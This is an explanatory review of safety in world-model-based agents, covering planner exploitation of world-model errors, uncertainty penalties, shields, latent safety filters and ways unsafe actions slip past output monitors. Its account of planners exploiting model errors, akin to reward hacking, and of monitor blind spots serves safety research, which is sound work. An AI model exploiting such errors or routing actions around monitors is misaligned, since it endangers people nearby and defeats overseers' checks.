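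If a robot's world model wrongly predicts that the robot can pass through a table, replanning corrects the robot's estimate of where it is, but not that prediction. The robot may keep pushing until it learns from new data or somebody moves it.

A world model that is accurate for nearly every plan can still lead a planner to choose one whose result the model overestimates. Suppose the model is accurate for 99 plans in 100, and for the remaining one it predicts a better result than any plan can achieve. A planner that compares 128 independent plans has a 72% chance of including at least one overrated plan, and whenever that happens it will choose an overrated plan. With 1,000 plans, the chance is above 99.99%.

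Wrong predictions can also do harm when an agent doesn't search over possible plans. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving, dragging the person. The paper treats this as model exploitation, but a car could make the same mistake even if no planner had singled out the faulty prediction.

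### How errors compound

Each step of an imagined rollout starts from the state predicted by the step before. If every step has an independent 1% chance of error, a rollout of $n$ steps is error-free with probability $0.99^n$, which is about 61% for 50 steps and 37% for 100. With a 0.1% error rate, the probability falls to 37% after 1,000 steps, which is only 50 seconds of play at Minecraft's 20 steps a second.

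In practice, predictions of a robot's movements are usually slightly off at every step, and some of these small errors fade while others grow. The errors also depend on each other, because once a rollout has drifted into a situation that the training data did not cover, later predictions tend to get worse. How quickly this happens depends on the task, as Newt's mixed results with 48-step plans showed.

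Errors don't have to accumulate if the world has a limited number of exact states. *Stable Planning through Aligned Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Soltani and Agostinelli, 2026) trained a world model whose latent states consist of discrete values, and rounded each prediction to the nearest allowed value. If the network outputs 0.93 where the right value is 1, rounding removes the error before the next step. The model ran for thousands of steps without accumulating any error, and the agent solved more than 89% of Rubik's Cube problems under 16 kinds of visual change, such as blurring and different lighting. With continuous latent states, the predictions degraded. Rounding works well for puzzles, but a robot arm's position has no natural set of values to round to.

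Most agents' main defence against model error is to keep rollouts short and use the value function to estimate the return beyond them. However, if the value function learns from imagined rollouts, it can pick up the world model's errors too.

### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the problem by how a world model ranks policies. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the real environment's transition function and $\mathcal{T}'$ the world model's. The two are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

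$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)$$

In the robot example, driving around the table is actually better, but the world model ranks driving through it higher. The definition is adapted from Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, with two transition functions in place of two reward functions.

The main theorem shows that exploitability is almost unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. Suppose the set contains some policy and every policy with only slightly different action probabilities. The world model is then exploitable unless its ranking of the policies in the set exactly matches their ranking by real return, or all of them have the same return in reality or in the world model.

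The proof uses very small changes to a policy, such as turning left 51% of the time instead of 50%. If a change raises the real return but lowers the predicted one, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. To avoid reversed pairs, the real and predicted returns must rise and fall together under every small change. The paper proves that they must then rank every pair of policies in the same order, even when the two policies are very different.

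The theorem still applies to agents trained until they perform well, because the policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best possible form a large enough set. The same is true of the policies that almost always take the same action in each state.

A faulty reward could also have produced any reversal that a faulty world model causes. For any two policies that the world model puts in the wrong order, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* constructs a false reward that ranks them in the same wrong order in the real environment. This reward scores each state-action pair by how much more often the worse policy actually visits it than the better one does. For the robot, this would mean rewarding the time it spends pushing against the table.

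Some reward errors mislead an agent in ways that no world-model error can. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and the true reward is 1 for each press of the left button. A false reward that gives 1 for each press of the right button instead ranks the policies in the wrong order. A mistake about what the buttons do could not cause this reversal, because the true reward depends only on which button the agent presses.

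This difference matters for the one encouraging result about reward hacking, that a finite list of policies nearly always allows a useful, unhackable proxy reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its exact opposite and stops when two policies first tie, before the ranking of any pair has reversed. A world model has no exact opposite, because its probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Returns are also linear in rewards but not in these probabilities.

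The paper gives an example in which the guarantee fails. An agent starts in one of two rooms and earns 1 for pulling lever A in the first room or lever B in the second. It has three policies: pull the correct lever in both rooms, pull the wrong one in both, or always pull A. The first always earns the full reward, the second earns nothing, and the third falls in between, no matter how the rooms connect. Every possible world model therefore ranks the three correctly. The guarantee would require a model that ranks them differently from reality but without reversals, and no such model exists here. Since no reversal is possible, the example is harmless. It disproves the general guarantee but doesn't show that short lists of policies are dangerous. Whether a simple condition would restore the guarantee is an open question.

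The theorem about large sets also has narrower practical implications than the paper's title might suggest, because it shows that a reversed pair exists but not how large the reversal is or how likely an agent is to find it. A world model counts as exploitable even if it reverses the ranking of two nearly identical policies by only a billionth of a point, and the paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. Its proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions. Practice in imperfect world models has clearly helped real robots, as in the *WoVR+* experiments.

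### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also considers a weaker requirement, which ignores reversals unless both differences in return are larger than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the world model's largest error, over all states and actions, in the probability of any outcome. Larger reversals are then impossible as long as

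$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The left side is the *effective horizon*, which is roughly the number of future steps that count. $H$ is the *safe horizon*. With an error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1,

$$H = \frac{2 + \sqrt{400}}{2} = 11$$

An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ has an effective horizon of 10, so it is within the limit.

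The formula comes from a bound on how wrong the world model can be about a single policy. If $h$ is the effective horizon, the predicted return can differ from the real one by at most

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta}$$

If two policies swap places by more than $\varepsilon$ in both rankings, the errors in their returns add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one error exceeds $\varepsilon$. This cannot happen while $B$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so the safe horizon is the value of $h$ at which $B = \varepsilon$. This limit is exact in the sense that some pairs of environments and world models exceed the tolerance as soon as the horizon passes it.

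Longer horizons require much greater accuracy. Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. In the example above, the tolerance was one-eleventh of the highest possible return. To keep the same proportion at 333 steps, the largest error would have to be about 0.0003, which is about 33 times smaller than in the example.

The hardest condition to meet is that $\delta$ covers every state and action. If the world model assigns probability 1 to a wrong outcome in even one case, such as driving into the table, $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to $1 + \varepsilon$, or 2 steps in the example, even if the agent never goes near the table. Developers also have no practical way to measure the largest error of a world model that learns from camera images. The formula shows how accuracy limits planning, but it can't certify that a real agent is safe.

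### Accurate on average

Training usually reduces a world model's average error, but that error can fall a long way without improving the agent's plans. Zhaohui Wang tested this in *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, using a simulated arena 10 metres square. A robot had to reach a goal among eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it sensed by lidar, a laser range finder. Its planner compared 50 plans of 10 steps each.

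Four types of world model were trained on the same 200 recorded episodes. The most accurate had half the average error of the least accurate, but the robot still collided in 12% of episodes when using it, compared with 14% for the least accurate. An ensemble of three models was the second most accurate but had the highest collision rate, 38%. For one type, training on 16 times as much data cut the average error by 70% but only lowered the collision rate from 16% to 14%.

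The survey by Wang and colleagues describes earlier studies in which more accurate predictions did not lead to better control. One likely reason is that errors in open space count as much towards the average as errors beside an obstacle, though only the latter are likely to cause a collision. The survey also warns that a deliberately corrupted world model may still look accurate in ordinary tests.

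### Penalties for uncertainty

Many methods try to keep the agent away from situations where the world model is unreliable. They rely on an estimate of *epistemic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty due to lack of data. This excludes randomness in the environment, such as the roll of a die, which no amount of data removes. Developers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble of world models on the same data and measuring how much their predictions disagree.

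Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two such methods from 2020, both for agents that learn only from recordings. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, lowers the predicted reward of each imagined step in proportion to the uncertainty $u(s,a)$:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Suppose these penalties come to 0.02 for the route around the table and 0.40 for the route through it. The scores become 0.37 and 0.19, so the planner takes the longer route. In MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, a rollout ends when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and the agent is placed in an artificial low-reward state that it cannot leave. A later method, from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), cuts rollouts short where the ensemble is uncertain and lets them run longer elsewhere.

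This kind of caution can work on physical machines. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, used an uncertainty-aware world model to make learning from recordings succeed on real robots. Such caution has the same disadvantage as pessimistic reward scoring, since the agent may also avoid good options just because they are unfamiliar.

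In the obstacle arena, however, penalising uncertainty was associated with more collisions. Wang compared it with three other warning signals, using the same world model and planner each time. The first was a small network that had learned from past collisions. The other two were the predicted time until the robot came too close to something and the distance to the nearest obstacle. The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision:

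| Weight of the signal | Uncertainty | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Wang explains that uncertainty and danger occur in different places. A wall right in front of the robot is dangerous but easy to predict, while an open area with little training data is uncertain but safe. The uncertainty penalty therefore pushes the robot towards predictable places, which may be close to obstacles. In pairs of one state that led to a collision and one that did not, uncertainty was higher in the collision state only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

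With 200 episodes, each rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so chance may explain part of the rise from 26% to 34%. The gap between the uncertainty penalty and the collision predictor is much too large to be due to chance.

The comparison also favours the other signals in some ways. Distance to the nearest obstacle almost defines a collision, and the planner calculated it from a map of the obstacles' current positions. The collision predictor's success is harder to explain, because its listed inputs are only the robot's own position, speed and action, while the obstacles are placed differently in each episode. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the agent sees only part of the situation and a small difference in position can cause a crash. Uncertainty penalties gave more sensible results in smoother, fully visible settings.

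MOPO and MOReL are meant to stop an agent from relying on predictions that have little data behind them, which is a different problem from the one in the arena. Accurate predictions of a crash don't fall into this category. If the reward accounts for crashes, a planner can avoid the ones its world model predicts correctly. Developers who want to prevent a specific kind of accident therefore need a separate signal for it, and Wang recommends checking that signal against recorded accidents before using it.

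Uncertainty penalties can also fail at their original purpose. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of latent world model that earlier Dreamer agents used. On four simulated tasks, including running and hopping, they compared imagined rollouts of 50 steps with the simulator's results for the same actions. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar situation, the ensemble disagreed strongly at first, but the disagreement soon fell to the level seen in familiar situations while the error in the predicted position of the body kept growing.

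The rollouts seem to drift back towards situations that were common in the training data. For instance, a runner that would fall over in the real environment might return to a normal stride in the rollout. The ensemble members' predictions would then agree, because they were all trained on many normal strides. A trained agent spends most of its time doing well, so these familiar situations tend to have high rewards, and the imagined rollouts did consistently overestimate the reward. A penalty based on disagreement between ensemble members would miss much of this error.

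Berger and colleagues saw a different pattern in an older type of world model, which predicts joint positions and speeds directly. Its predictions became unstable in unfamiliar situations and its uncertainty stayed high, so penalizing uncertainty could have caught the problem. They base the idea of drift on plots of the latent states and call it an observation, not a definitive finding. They did not test Dreamer 4's newer design.

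According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, Tianhe Yu and colleagues found settings in which uncertainty estimates were too unreliable to help. COMBO, the 2021 method from Yu's team, lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty.

### Repairing the world model

Developers can also correct a world model's errors instead of avoiding them. The most direct way is to collect real experience where the predictions are wrong. An agent that keeps learning does this automatically. For example, a robot whose world model predicts that it can drive through a table will try, fail, and learn that tables are solid. But it has to make the mistake first, which is unacceptable if the obstacle is a person. Agents that learn only from recordings can't correct their errors this way.

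Human feedback could replace some of that experience, since people can often see that an imagined clip is impossible. But the usual method of asking which of two clips is better may make the problem worse. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two imagined clips of an agent in a maze. In one, the agent walks to the goal in seven steps. In the other, it gets there in three by passing through a wall. A person judging how well the agent does the task may prefer the second clip because the agent arrives sooner. A reward model trained on that answer would favour plans that exploit the world model's errors.

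In the DROPJ driving study, people could skip clips with visual glitches. Skipping keeps misleading answers out of the training data, but it doesn't correct the world model's errors, which the planner can still find.

RENEW asks which of the two clips is more realistic, and uses the answers to train the world model itself. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each clip's reward with the log-probability that the world model assigns to its transitions:

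$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \sigma\big(\ell(\tau) - \ell(\tau')\big), \qquad \ell(\tau) = \sum_t \log \hat{\mathcal{T}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

If people prefer clips in which walls stop the agent, training makes those transitions more probable and passing through walls less probable.

One comparison gives very little information about a whole world model. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch on small puzzles, they needed about a million labelled comparisons to match or beat models trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. DROPJ's labellers took 8 seconds per comparison, and at that rate a million comparisons would take one person more than 2,200 hours.

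Repairing a model that already works takes far less effort. RENEW trains an ensemble of three models, collects labels mostly for situations in which they disagree, then retrains them and repeats. On mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 of these targeted labels raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number of labels for randomly chosen situations raised it to 93.2%. At the same 8 seconds each, 1,600 labels would take about three and a half hours. The advantage was smaller on mazes of 20 by 20 squares, where targeted labels reached 94.9% and random ones 93.2%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, targeted labels improved the world model, but random ones made it worse.

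A program that knew the true rules supplied all of these labels, so the experiments don't show how well people would label the clips. Each comparison covered a single step in a simple puzzle, where a mistake is easy to see. People might miss the error in a clip where a robot's foot grips the floor slightly too well, and RENEW is only meant to fix obvious violations. The experiments measured prediction accuracy, not whether a planner exploited the repaired model less. RENEW uses disagreement to find errors, so it would probably miss the confident errors that Berger and colleagues found.

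### Switching to a safe policy

An agent can also follow a cautious policy by default and use the planner's proposal only when it looks better. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes such an agent, SPOWL, built on TD-MPC2. Besides the reward, SPOWL learns a *cost* that counts safety violations. One value function, $Q$, estimates future reward, and another, $Q_c$, estimates future cost. The cautious policy learns to collect reward while keeping the expected cost close to zero.

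At each step, the planner looks three steps ahead and proposes an action, $a_{\text{plan}}$. The agent takes it only if both of these conditions hold:

$$Q(z, a_{\text{plan}}) \ge Q(z, \pi(z)) \quad \text{and} \quad Q_c(z, a_{\text{plan}}) \le Q_c(z, \pi(z))$$

Otherwise, it takes the safe policy's action, $\pi(z)$. Both comparisons use the latent state of the most recent real observation, so errors in the imagined steps cannot directly affect them.

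Latyshev and colleagues tested SPOWL on simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards. They compared it with plain TD-MPC2, which ignores safety, and with SafeDreamer, a safety-focused version of Dreamer. Each cell gives the return, followed by the cost per episode:

| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reaching goals | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 |
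| The same with more hazards | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 |
| Simple robot, pressing buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| Car, reaching goals | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 |
| Dog-like robot, reaching goals | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 |

SPOWL avoided most of the violations and, in the easier tasks, lost little reward. SafeDreamer was often safer still, but mainly because it did very little. Switching between the safe policy and the planner explains only part of SPOWL's advantage, since both take cost into account. When Latyshev and colleagues tested each alone, the planner did better in tasks with simple movement, and the policy learned faster with the dog-like robot. Switching gave the highest reward in most tasks, with the planner choosing more than 60% of the actions.

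The switch relies on both value functions being accurate. If the robot has never touched a hazard, the cost estimate may be low for both actions, and the agent will follow the planner into the hazard. SPOWL learned about hazards by running into them. In the simplest task, its average cost of 0.0133 per step adds up to about 66,500 over 5 million training steps. TD-MPC2 accumulated nearly four times as much, but even SPOWL's total would rule out training this way on a real robot near people.

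The switch could instead depend on a monitor that predicts danger, but a monitor that uses the same world model can miss the same hazards, a weakness that *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) tries to address. An alarm can also be correct but come too late for the fallback to work, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey. If a car needs 20 metres to stop and the safe policy takes control 10 metres from a wall, the car will hit the wall even if the policy brakes perfectly.

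## What can an output monitor check when the outputs are actions?

A monitor can check an action itself, the outcome a world model predicts for it, or the actual outcome. Most monitors for model-based agents check predicted outcomes, because few actions are dangerous in every situation and checking actual outcomes detects accidents only after they happen. These monitors have prevented many accidents in games and simulations, but they miss hazards that the world model leaves out or mispredicts.

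### Why actions are harder to check than text

An output monitor for a language model usually checks finished text. A separate classifier or a second language model estimates how likely the answer is to be harmful, and the system withholds it if the estimate is above a threshold. This suits text because much of the harm is visible in the words. For example, instructions for making a nerve agent look dangerous regardless of who asked for them. There is also time to check the answer, since it has no effect until the system releases it.

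Some harmful text looks harmless, such as a program with a well-hidden flaw that does damage only when it runs. Most of an agent's actions are also hard to judge by looking at the action alone. The same command to turn a robot's wrist by 40 degrees may pour water into a glass or onto a laptop, and a mouse click at the same point on the screen may save a document or delete it.

A check on the action alone can still enforce fixed limits, such as a maximum motor speed or a ban on commands that erase a disk. These limits are fast to check and need no world model, but a robot arm can knock over a candle without exceeding a speed limit. To prevent that, the monitor needs the candle's location and a prediction of where the arm will go. Checking the observed outcome avoids prediction errors, but it helps only if the agent can still stop or undo the damage. For example, a gripper can loosen its hold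 when a bag starts to crumple, but loosening it after a glass has shattered doesn't help.

### Predicted costs inside the planner

A simple way to check predicted outcomes is to train the world model to predict a safety cost as well as a reward. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) did this with a Dreamer agent.

One version of SafeDreamer uses the predicted costs in planning. At each step, it samples 500 action sequences, each 15 steps long, and rolls them forward in the world model. Leaving out discounting, a plan counts as safe if

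$$\frac{L}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \hat c_{t+k} < b$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost of a step, $H$ is the length of the plan, $L$ is the length of an episode and $b$ is the cost allowed per episode. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 2, the predicted costs of a 15-step plan have to add up to less than 0.03. If enough plans pass, the planner keeps the ones with the highest predicted reward. If too few pass, it keeps the ones with the lowest predicted cost. It then samples new plans around those it kept, for six rounds in all.

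The limit is above zero because the cost network predicts a small positive cost even in a completely safe state, so a limit of zero could rule out every plan.

Another version penalises predicted cost only while training a policy on imagined rollouts, and the finished policy acts without any further check. SafeDreamer's best-known result comes from this version. On five simulated robot tasks with camera input, it earned about as much reward as earlier safe model-based methods, with 94.3% less cost. In a car-racing game where the cost counted steps with a skidding wheel, its average cost was 0.04 per episode, compared with 580 for an ordinary Dreamer agent, and its return was less than 2% lower. These results show that predicted costs can train an agent to behave safely, but they don't measure how well a monitor would catch an unsafe action.

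The planning version did better than the trained policy in a task with moving obstacles, where up-to-date predictions are useful. But a 15-step plan can end before a hazard comes into range, so Huang and colleagues also tried adding a long-term cost estimate. Latyshev and colleagues, who developed the rival method SPOWL, give the example of an agent with a three-step plan and a cost limit of 1 per plan, which could still collect about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

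A fixed limit on long-term cost caused a different problem in experiments. Early in training the agent is unsafe, so nearly every plan exceeds the limit and the agent hardly explores. SPOWL instead sets the limit to the average predicted cost of plans generated by its cautious policy, so the limit changes as that policy improves.

The information in the latent state matters too. When Huang and colleagues stopped training the world model to reconstruct camera images, the agent's safety violations did not fall. But Latyshev and colleagues found that adding a decoder to SPOWL left safety unchanged and lowered the reward. SPOWL received lidar readings instead of images, so its input already included the distance to each hazard. A network that learns from images has to extract that information, and may discard it if training doesn't encourage keeping it.

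A planner can exploit errors in its cost predictions, just as it can exploit errors in a reward model. A monitor outside the search is less vulnerable to this, as long as the planner doesn't keep proposing plans until one passes. Suppose a monitor has an independent 2% chance of missing each hazardous action. If the planner proposes 50 hazardous actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%.

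### Simulating ahead before each action

A *shield* checks each action just before the agent carries it out and replaces it if it looks unsafe. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built one for a Dreamer agent. It works as follows:

1. The agent's ordinary policy proposes an action.
2. The world model generates 512 imagined futures that begin with that action and continue with the ordinary policy. Each lasts 15 steps, and a cost value function extends the check to 30.
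3. The shield counts the futures without a violation.
4. If at least 99% are safe, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to minimise cost chooses a different one.

The 99% comes from the rule that the safe share must be at least $1 - \Delta + \epsilon$, where $\Delta = 0.1$ is the highest acceptable chance of a violation and $\epsilon = 0.09$ is a margin for errors in the estimate. An action passes if at least 507 of the 512 futures are safe. The rule is meant to ensure only a 90% chance of avoiding a violation over the next 30 steps, which would be far too low for a car.

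Goodall and Belardinelli also prove how many futures the shield needs. With a perfect model of the environment, the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true chance of staying safe, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of futures $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For 512 futures and a margin of 0.09, that probability is above 99.9%. A learned world model requires four times as many futures for the same probability, so 512 give only about 75%. Even the 75% figure assumes that the world model's probability for any event one step ahead is never wrong by more than $0.09/30$, or 0.003. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong. More futures reduce the sampling error, but they can't correct a world model that makes the same mistake in all of them.

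They tested the shield on five Atari games, with one training run of 10 million steps per game. The table gives the total number of violations during training:

| Game | What counts as a violation | Without shield | With shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kung-Fu Master | Losing energy or a life | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Double Dunk | Going out of bounds or shooting too early | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
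| Seaquest | Being hit, running out of oxygen or surfacing without a diver | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |
| Assault | Being hit or overheating | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| Enduro | Crashing the car | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |

The shield did not noticeably lower the best score in any game, and in Seaquest the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550. Avoiding damage helps a player score in these games, so the results don't show how much reward an agent would lose by using a shield when safety and reward conflict. In Enduro, two model-free agents without a shield crashed less often than the shielded agent, and Goodall and Belardinelli could not explain why.

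Like SPOWL, the shield learned about hazards from the agent's own violations, so developers of a physical robot would need to train the shield on recordings or in a simulator. They might not have to train the backup policy, since a slow vehicle could have a fixed policy of braking.

### Filters that estimate whether the agent can still recover

Simulating hundreds of futures before every action takes a lot of computing. A *latent safety filter* does most of this work in advance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced a version that works with camera images. People label examples of failure, and a classifier learns a margin $\ell(z)$ that is negative when the latent state $z$ represents a failure. A safety value function then learns whether the agent can avoid failure from each state. In simplified form,

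$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}$$

where $f(z,a)$ is the next latent state that the world model predicts. $V(z)$ is the smallest margin that the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A car that can no longer stop before it reaches a wall has not failed yet, so $\ell$ is positive, but $V$ is already negative.

When the agent proposes an action, the filter computes $V$ for the predicted next state. The agent takes the action if the value is positive, and a safe policy learned together with $V$ takes over if it is negative. A well-trained filter therefore intervenes while recovery is still possible, which a check for immediate failure would not do.

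This design can cover accidents that are hard to define with a formula, such as a spill or a toppling stack of blocks. In *AnySafe* (2025), a user can supply an image after training to specify what to avoid. The filter then treats latent states similar enough to that image as failures.

But the filter depends on the world model twice, because $V$ learns from imagined futures and the filter predicts another future each time it checks an action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* therefore accounts for how unfamiliar a situation is. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adds a check on observed outcomes by comparing the latent state the world model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new observation. The filter uses recent differences between the two to set a range of plausible prediction errors, then uses the lowest safety value within that range. If a robot slides further than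 predicted on a wet floor, for example, the filter becomes more cautious about the robot's next movements.

### Language models that describe imagined futures

A cost predictor covers only the kinds of accident labelled in its training data, but a vision-language model could apply a written instruction that nobody anticipated when the robot was trained. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) built such a system, FOREWARN, for a real robot arm.

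The arm's policy, trained to imitate people, proposes 100 plans, and FOREWARN groups them into six. A Dreamer-type world model predicts the latent states each plan would lead to. A Llama 3.2 language model fine-tuned to interpret these states then describes each outcome in a sentence, for example that the robot grasps the cup by its handle. The same language model uses the six descriptions and the user's instruction to pick a plan.

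Wu and colleagues compared FOREWARN with a classifier that was trained on the same latent states to predict only success or failure. They tested both with the original instructions and with new ones. The new instruction for the cup, for example, warned that its handle was covered in oil. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

| Instruction | Method | Cup | Bag of chips | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
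| Original | Policy alone | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Original | Success classifier | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Original | FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| New | Policy alone | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| New | Success classifier | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| New | FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 60% |

The classifier did as well as FOREWARN as long as the meaning of success stayed the same. When the meaning changed, the classifier kept choosing plans that suited the old instruction and did worse than no selection. FOREWARN could adapt because it used descriptions in words.

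FOREWARN's descriptions were also often wrong. On the cup and bag tasks, 82% were correct. The figure was 85% with latent states from the real future instead of predicted ones, so most of the errors came from interpreting the latent states rather than predicting them. Without this fine-tuning, GPT-4o described only 35% of outcomes correctly from decoded images of the predicted future, and only 52% from real images. It often missed details such as whether the gripper held the edge of the bag or the middle. Newer models may be better at this, but a monitor that misses such details can't distinguish a firm grip from one that will crush the contents.

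FOREWARN also differs from a shield because it ranks plans and cannot reject them all. If all six plans would spill the water, the robot still carries out one of them. Developers could add an option to stop and ask for help. The whole procedure takes 3.7 seconds, which is acceptable for an arm that waits before reaching for a cup but too slow for a car in traffic.

### How an unsafe action gets past a monitor

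Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital plans to pass close to a parked trolley at 1.4 metres a second. Somebody is crouching behind the trolley, and the robot's camera shows only one of their feet. A monitor that checks predicted outcomes can miss the danger at several points.

The encoder may leave the foot out of the latent state. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot's internal state stops representing a hidden obstacle and the world model then predicts a clear path. Later steps that use only the latent state cannot restore the missing information.

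Even if the latent state includes the foot, the prediction may be wrong. For example, the world model may predict that the person will stay where they are when they are about to stand up and step into the corridor.

A decoded video may make this wrong prediction more convincing. It can show the robot passing the trolley with plenty of room, in sharp detail with realistic shadows. Wang and colleagues warn that realistic images can hide errors about causes and physics. A person or vision-language model judging the video would have no reason to object, because the video shows a safe event.

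The monitor may also predict the collision but allow the action because the risk is below its threshold. With Goodall and Belardinelli's settings, an action passes if up to 5 of the 512 futures end in a collision. A robot that took a 5-in-512 risk once a minute would hit somebody about every 100 minutes, even if every predicted probability were correct.

Finally, the warning may come too late. If the monitor took as long as FOREWARN does and the robot kept moving, the robot would travel more than 5 metres before the monitor produced a result.

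The monitor has to succeed at all five of these points to stop such an action. If it succeeds at each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it stops only about 77% of these actions.

### What a separate model or sensor adds

The planner and the monitor often use the same world model, which makes some of these failures much more likely. If the latent state leaves out the foot, the planner chooses the route past the trolley because it looks clear, and the monitor approves it for the same reason. If the planner overlooks one hazard in 20, adding an independent monitor with the same miss rate would reduce the combined failures to one in 400, but a monitor that overlooks exactly the same hazards would leave them at one in 20.

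Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball towards a goal. The maze contains a randomly placed block, which appears in the camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and speed. Before each group of five pushes, a filter decides whether to allow them or make the ball brake. An action counts as a hazard if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows.

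One experiment compared three filters that received the same images and measurements. The first used the planner's own latent state, the second used a latent state from a world model that had also been trained on safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

To make the comparison fair, Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold by *conformal calibration*. They took one hazard from each of 598 recorded episodes, scored these hazards with the filter, and set the threshold at the 11th lowest danger score. A new hazard drawn in the same way then has at most a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold and getting through. This limit holds for any filter, but a poor one has to refuse many safe actions to meet it.

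The first three columns of results below come from recorded actions. The last three show what happened when the planner ran with each filter:

| Filter | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Episodes ending at a wall | Episodes ending at the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
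| Latent state trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The filter that shared the planner's latent state met the 2% target overall, but it accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. Walls caused most of the hazards, and the filter caught enough of those to keep its overall error rate low. A monitor can therefore have a low average error rate even if it often misses one type of hazard.

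A further test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state treated both scenes the same way in every pair, refusing the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepting it in both in the other 116. The filter with the separate encoder was correct in both scenes for 86% of the pairs.

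The separate encoder's latent state had only 20 numbers, compared with 192 for the planner's, so size does not explain its success. The planner's encoder had learned to help predict the next latent state, which it could do well without representing the block. Adding safety labels to the same training changed little.

With the shared latent state, the filter mostly made the robot overcautious. The robot had few collisions because the filter stopped it before it reached most of its goals. The separate encoder allowed as many successes as no filter, but the ball hit walls more often than with the other filters. In the runs with a planner, collisions with the block occurred in only a few episodes (3% and 1% of 150), so the results from recorded actions are better evidence about the block.

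These results come from one maze and one world model, which was not trained to reconstruct images. A world model with a decoder might have kept the block in its latent state. The 2% limit also applies only to hazards like those in the recordings, which came from random actions. A planner proposes different actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Comparing predictions with later observations, as *When World Models Lie* does, would not necessarily reveal a hazard missing from the predictions. If the encoder omits the block, both the predicted and the observed latent states will lack it, and they may agree perfectly until the ball hits the block.

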